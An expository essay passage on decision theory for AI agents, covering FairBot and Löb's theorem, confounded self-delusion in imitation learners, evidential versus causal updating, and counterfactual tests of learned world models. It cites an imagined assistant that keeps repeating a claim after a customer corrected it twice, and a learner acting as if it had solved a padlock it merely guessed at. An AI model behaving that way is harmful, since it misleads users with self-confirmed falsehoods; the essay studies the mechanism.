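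Löb's theorem can also lead to good outcomes. *Math for AI safety* presents an earlier result about FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code in a prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate if there is a proof that both cooperate, because each will find that proof. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so they cooperate. Real programs can't search forever, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a version for limited searches, in which two copies of a similar program both cooperate once the limit on the length of their proofs is high enough. This result assumes less than earlier proofs did about how efficiently a logical system can check its own proofs.

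These programs cooperate without working out what would happen if they did something else. FairBot follows a fixed rule for acting on a proof and never compares its options. So the results make Löb's theorem more useful for designing programs, but they don't show how the agent in the five-and-ten problem can suppose that it takes the 10.

Researchers still have no agreed account of logical counterfactuals, and other recent work mostly avoids them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI system that answers questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. To stop its predictions from influencing events, users could ask what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. But if the scenario is inconsistent with the system's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. The paper suggests that a second copy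 of the system could check whether revealing an answer might cause harm, which could make a bad answer less dangerous but wouldn't correct it.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, return to the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. Their agents learn to predict their own actions along with everything else, and they treat each possible action as evidence about what similar agents will do. An agent that faces its copy expects the copy to match it, so it cooperates. It doesn't have to find its own algorithm in the other machine or suppose that its code has a different output. But it needs an expectation for each action it considers, even one it has become certain it won't take.

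## A learner that treats its own actions as evidence about how the world works

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues built are right to treat their own actions as evidence, because their copies act the same way. But a learner can also wrongly treat its actions as evidence if it learns from people who knew something it doesn't.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. The learner trains on recordings of demonstrators who knew where the prize was and opened the right box 95 per cent of the time. The recordings show which box each demonstrator opened and whether the prize was inside, but not what the demonstrator knew. The learner then plays by predicting which box a demonstrator would open and opening that box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one half and happens to pick the left one.

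If it conditions on this choice as it would on a demonstrator's, then

Pr(prize on left | opens left) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

It would have been just as confident about the right box if it had picked that one. But it picked blindly, so it finds the prize only half the time. If it instead treats its choice as an intervention, which cuts the link between the prize's location and the choice, then

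Pr(prize on left | do(opens left)) = Pr(prize on left) = 0.5

The general diagnosis comes from Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*. In their version the expert is always right, so the learner becomes certain of whichever box it picks. They call this a self-delusion and trace it to a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the action and the result. Their remedy is that a learner should treat its own past actions as interventions and everything it observes as ordinary evidence. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the learner observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are then (∝ means "is proportional to"):

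conditioning: Pr(θ | a, o) ∝ Pr(θ) × Pr(a | θ) × Pr(o | θ, a)

intervening: Pr(θ | do(a), o) ∝ Pr(θ) × Pr(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out Pr(a | θ), the probability that a demonstrator would take this action if θ were true. The learner can still learn from the results of its action, but not from the action itself.

Ortega and colleagues compared the two rules on five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. When a learner that conditions on its own choice plays a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3, so a losing play doubles them overall. With the intervention rule, the same loss cuts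 the odds to a third.

They ran each rule three times, with twenty plays per run. Of the three learners that conditioned on their choices, one played the same bad machine 19 times, although it paid out only five times, and never tried the best one. Another mostly played a different bad machine, and the third happened to settle on the best. The three learners that used interventions all tried several machines, and each played the best one in at least four of its last five plays. Six runs can illustrate how the delusion works, but they are too few to measure how common it is.

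### Training a learner to ignore its own choices

A learner with a complete model of the hidden facts can simply drop the factor Pr(a | θ). A neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence has no separate factor to drop. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a method of training that they call counterfactual teaching. For the two boxes, it would work like this:

1. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, but doesn't tell the learner.
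2. The learner gives a probability to each box the expert might open, then draws its own choice from these probabilities.
3. The learner opens the box it drew and stores this choice in its memory.
4. The expert reveals which box it would have opened, and the training procedure penalizes the learner for having given that box a low probability.

The learner gets the usual penalty for failing to predict its observations. Because it never knows where the prize is when it chooses, its choices during training are unrelated to the prize's location. It therefore learns not to treat its choices as evidence of where the prize is.

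This needs an expert who can respond to whatever the learner does, but often there are only recordings. If the learner opens the left box and the recorded expert opened the right one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The learner could switch to a recording that begins with the left box, but the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. More recordings don't help, because the hidden fact influenced all of them. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem and thought any solution would need assumptions about what the hidden factors are.

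The same confusion can affect a language model, which may treat a sentence it has just added to the conversation as if someone who knew the facts had written it. Their paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that returns to its claim about cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it twice. Conditioning a model on a goal can also mislead it. Someone might tell the model to assume a high score and predict the actions that led to it, but choosing that goal is itself an action and gives no information about the task. The researchers expect little harm where the observations make the hidden fact obvious.

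*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports a later experiment that produced the delusion in a padlock game. Part of the code was the same in every game and the rest was random. The learner trained on games played by experts who knew the code and opened the padlock on the first try. When it played, it set the fixed part correctly, guessed the rest, and then behaved as if it had solved the game. Further training on its own output reduced the delusion.

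This seems to conflict with a warning from Ortega and colleagues that a language model retrained on its own text will only confirm its delusions. The difference is probably whether the new data include the consequences of the learner's actions. A learner can tell from a record of wrong guesses followed by a closed padlock that its guesses aren't an expert's, but a web page full of its own claims about the menu gives it no such evidence.

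### When an action is real evidence

The learner goes wrong with the boxes only when it applies to itself a statistic that is true of the demonstrators. If it knows it is picking blindly, it has a credence of 0.5 that the prize is on the left, conditional on either choice. Its mistake is therefore not an argument against evidential decision theory (EDT).

Now suppose that a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time has forecast the learner's choice and put the prize in the box she expected it to open. Records of earlier players could look exactly like the recordings of the demonstrators. But this time the learner really will find the prize 95 per cent of the time, although its choice doesn't cause the prize to be there. In a third version, a host places the prize after seeing the choice. The choice then causes the location, and an intervention changes the probability too, as Ortega and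 colleagues point out. The same statistics fit all three situations, so the learner has to know which one it is in.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, work out what the two decision theories imply for an agent that acts many times and is part of the world it models. Write h for the history of its actions and observations so far, a for its next action, e for the observation that follows and u(e) for the utility of that observation. The agent's policy π specifies an action for every history. The value of an action is then

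V(h, a) = Σ Pr(e | ...) × (u(e) + V(h, a, e))

The sum runs over the possible observations, and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π until the end of the agent's life. The theories differ in the condition that replaces the dots:

- action-evidential: Pr(e | h, a)
- policy-evidential: Pr(e | h, a, and the agent follows π from then on)
- causal: Pr(e | h, do(a))

Let s be the hidden state of the world, which can influence both the agent's actions and what it observes. Each probability then splits into a credence about the hidden state and a prediction from that state:

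- action-evidential: Σ Pr(s | h, a) × Pr(e | s, h, a)
- policy-evidential: Σ Pr(s | h, a, π) × Pr(e | s, h, a, π)
- causal: Σ Pr(s | h) × Pr(e | s, h, a)

The action-evidential and causal versions differ only in the first factor. They give the same value if the next action is no evidence about s, as when the learner picks a box blindly, or once the agent knows s. There is only one causal version, because an agent that intervenes on its whole future policy still gets no evidence about the hidden state.

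The two evidential agents choose differently in a case about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten that it would enjoy petting. Petting is evidence of infection, so both evidential agents decide not to pet. But the policy-evidential agent counts this decision as evidence before it meets any kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy and doesn't go to the doctor. The action-evidential agent does go, as does the causal agent, which also pets the kitten. Everitt and colleagues think that an agent should pet the kitten but take only one box in Newcomb's problem, so they accept neither evidential nor causal decision theory.

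How the agent decides determines whether its refusal is evidence about its health. If the refusal comes from a calculation that healthy and infected agents would both make, it is not evidence. The statistic would again be true only of others, such as people who pet kittens on impulse.

All three versions also condition on past actions, because these are part of h. This would be the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe if the agent used the demonstrators' statistics as a model of itself. Even the causal agent would then keep a credence of 0.5 while choosing a box and move to 0.95 once it had chosen, before opening anything. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent has an accurate model, which includes how the hidden state affects its own actions. The model is deliberately inaccurate in one respect. It gives every action some probability, even if the agent's policy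 rules it out, because the agent couldn't otherwise condition on taking it.

The causal formula also depends on what the modeller includes in the hidden state. Suppose the learner's model has no variable for the prize's location and represents only that opening a box succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The intervention do(a) then has no hidden variable to hold fixed, so it also gives 0.95. Everitt and colleagues show that one can always merge the hidden states into one without changing the probability of any action or observation. Merging them leaves the evidential values unchanged and makes the causal values equal to the action-evidential ones. They regard it as an open question which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

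An agent's action is real evidence about what a copy of it will do, because identical programs with the same input act alike, even when neither has taken that action before. The causal graphs that Everitt and colleagues use leave out this logical connection, but an evidential agent could learn it from its own record. In a hundred games against a copy, the two actions would match every time, while choosing a box blindly a hundred times would win about fifty prizes.

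### The same world under every action

Engineers now build robots and other agents that plan with learned world models. Each model is a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next from its observations and a possible action. The agent can compare several actions by running the model on each one before it acts. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) requires these comparisons to meet a "same-world constraint". If a robot imagines gripping an object from a different direction, the object's later motion should change, but its mass, its friction and the lighting should not.

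Training data can lead a model to break this requirement. Suppose human operators could feel how heavy each box was, and gripped heavy boxes from below and light ones from the side, but only video of their work was kept. Side grips usually worked in the recordings because the boxes were light. If a robot uses a model trained on these recordings to compare the two grips on one unfamiliar box, the model will in effect assume the box is light when it predicts the result of the side grip and heavy when it predicts the result of the grip from below.

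Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, treat this as a general weakness, because standard world models learn what tends to follow an action in the data, not what the action brings about. But Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, prove that the two can coincide. For a recorded history h and an action a,

Pr(next state | h, a) = Pr(next state | h, do(a))

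if h contains everything that influenced the operators' choice and also affects the result, and if operators sometimes took action a after such a history. (They also assume that replacing the action leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.) A hidden weight does no harm by itself. If the operators didn't know the weight either, their grips carry no information about it, and the model gives a correct average over heavy and light boxes. The equation fails when they knew something that the recordings leave out. Engineers can then record what the operators knew, have the robot try actions at random, or model the hidden influence explicitly.

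Even a correct average doesn't determine what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose that pushing a box succeeds half the time and so does pulling it. Both actions might work on the same boxes, so that switching from one to the other never matters. Or each might work exactly where the other fails, so that switching from a push to a pull turns a success into a failure half the time. Nobody can observe both actions on the same box in the same circumstances, so the recordings are consistent with both possibilities. An agent that only maximizes expected utility can ignore the difference, since the averages determine its choice. But an agent needs more than averages to learn from a single failure or limit the risk of making things worse.

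Several recent methods therefore keep the circumstances of an actual event and change only the action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of a boat in an unseen current. Suppose the model predicts that the boat will move 10 metres east if it steers east and 10 metres north if it steers north. The boat steers east and ends up 10 metres east and 2 metres south. The model's error was therefore 2 metres south, and adding this error to the prediction for steering north gives an estimate of 8 metres north. This estimate is exact if the effects of the engine and the current add up. If the effect of steering depends on the current, it is an approximation that works best over short times.

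*Look Back* (2026) likewise reuses the random influences behind an actual event, so that the imagined alternatives differ in the action and not in luck. This also makes comparisons more precise. Yang and colleagues calculate that it multiplies the variance of the estimated difference between two actions by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the actions' results. If ρ is 0.9, the variance is a tenth of what separate imagined runs would give.

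Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, design a test of whether a model that generates video really changes only what the action affects:

1. The model generates a video from a series of actions, and the testers store the random numbers it uses.
2. They return to some moment in the video and have the model generate the rest again, with the same random numbers but different actions.
3. They run an ordinary simulator from the same moment with both series of actions, which shows the region D that the change of action really affects.
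4. They compare the two generated videos outside D.

Their measure of error is

L = Σ d(new video outside D, original video outside D)

where d is the difference between two frames and the sum runs over all frames after the change. If a robot turns left instead of right and a distant wall changes colour, L goes up. Because both videos use the same random numbers, the testers can't blame the difference on chance.

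L doesn't cover everything in the same-world constraint. For example, it doesn't detect a box becoming lighter when the robot changes its grip, because the box is inside D. A model that ignored actions would also get a perfect L of zero. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes how one common training method allows this, because the model's prediction target already reflects what the action did and the model can match it without using the action. Ma and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which compares the new video inside D with the simulator's version.

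The paper illustrates the test only in a small grid world. There the model changed almost nothing outside D when the two runs shared their random numbers, but many differences appeared when they didn't. The paper gives no figures and leaves experiments on a full-scale video model for later, so it doesn't show how often such models break the constraint. The test also fails when the action moves the camera, because the whole picture changes and nothing lies outside D. The paper discusses another benchmark, What-If World, which compares videos whose inputs differ in one respect. This benchmark uses only each model's inputs and outputs, so testers can't make the two videos share random numbers, and a difference between them may be due to chance.

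### When the rules seem to depend on the action

The hidden fact can also be a rule about how things move. Suppose a robot works in rooms where the floor is equally likely to be slippery or sticky. Crates slide on slippery floors and won't move on sticky ones. The demonstrators knew which kind of floor they were on, and 95 per cent of the time they pushed crates on slippery floors and lifted them on sticky ones. A robot that conditions on its own choice will be 95 per cent confident that the floor is slippery if it pushes, and equally confident that it is sticky if it lifts. It plans as if its action determined how friction works in the room. The scientist betting on the laws did much the same with her theory L.

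The two cases look different once each agent knows which rule holds. Suppose some of the recordings also show the floor, and the robot sees a sticky floor before it chooses. Demonstrators pushed on 5 per cent of sticky floors, so the robot has learned that a push fails there. Seeing the floor corrects its predictions, because in its model the floor now stays sticky whichever action it considers. But even if the scientist is certain that L is true, on Lewis's account she must still suppose that L would have been false if she had written something else.

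Experience also corrects the robot. If it keeps a record of its pushes, it will find that the floor was slippery during only about half of them. A long record of lost bets wouldn't contradict the scientist in the same way, because it doesn't show what would have happened if she had written the other conclusion.

Neither the scientist nor the robot has to believe that it can change the laws. An agent with that belief would look at a sticky floor and expect a push to make it slippery. Lewis denies that the scientist has any such power. The robot may have no belief about its influence, only predictions for different actions based on recordings from different rooms. If a robot keeps pushing crates that won't move, its designers can't tell from this alone whether it has a confounded model or a false belief about its own powers. They can test this by showing it the sticky floor before it chooses.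 If its model is confounded, it will lift the crate instead.
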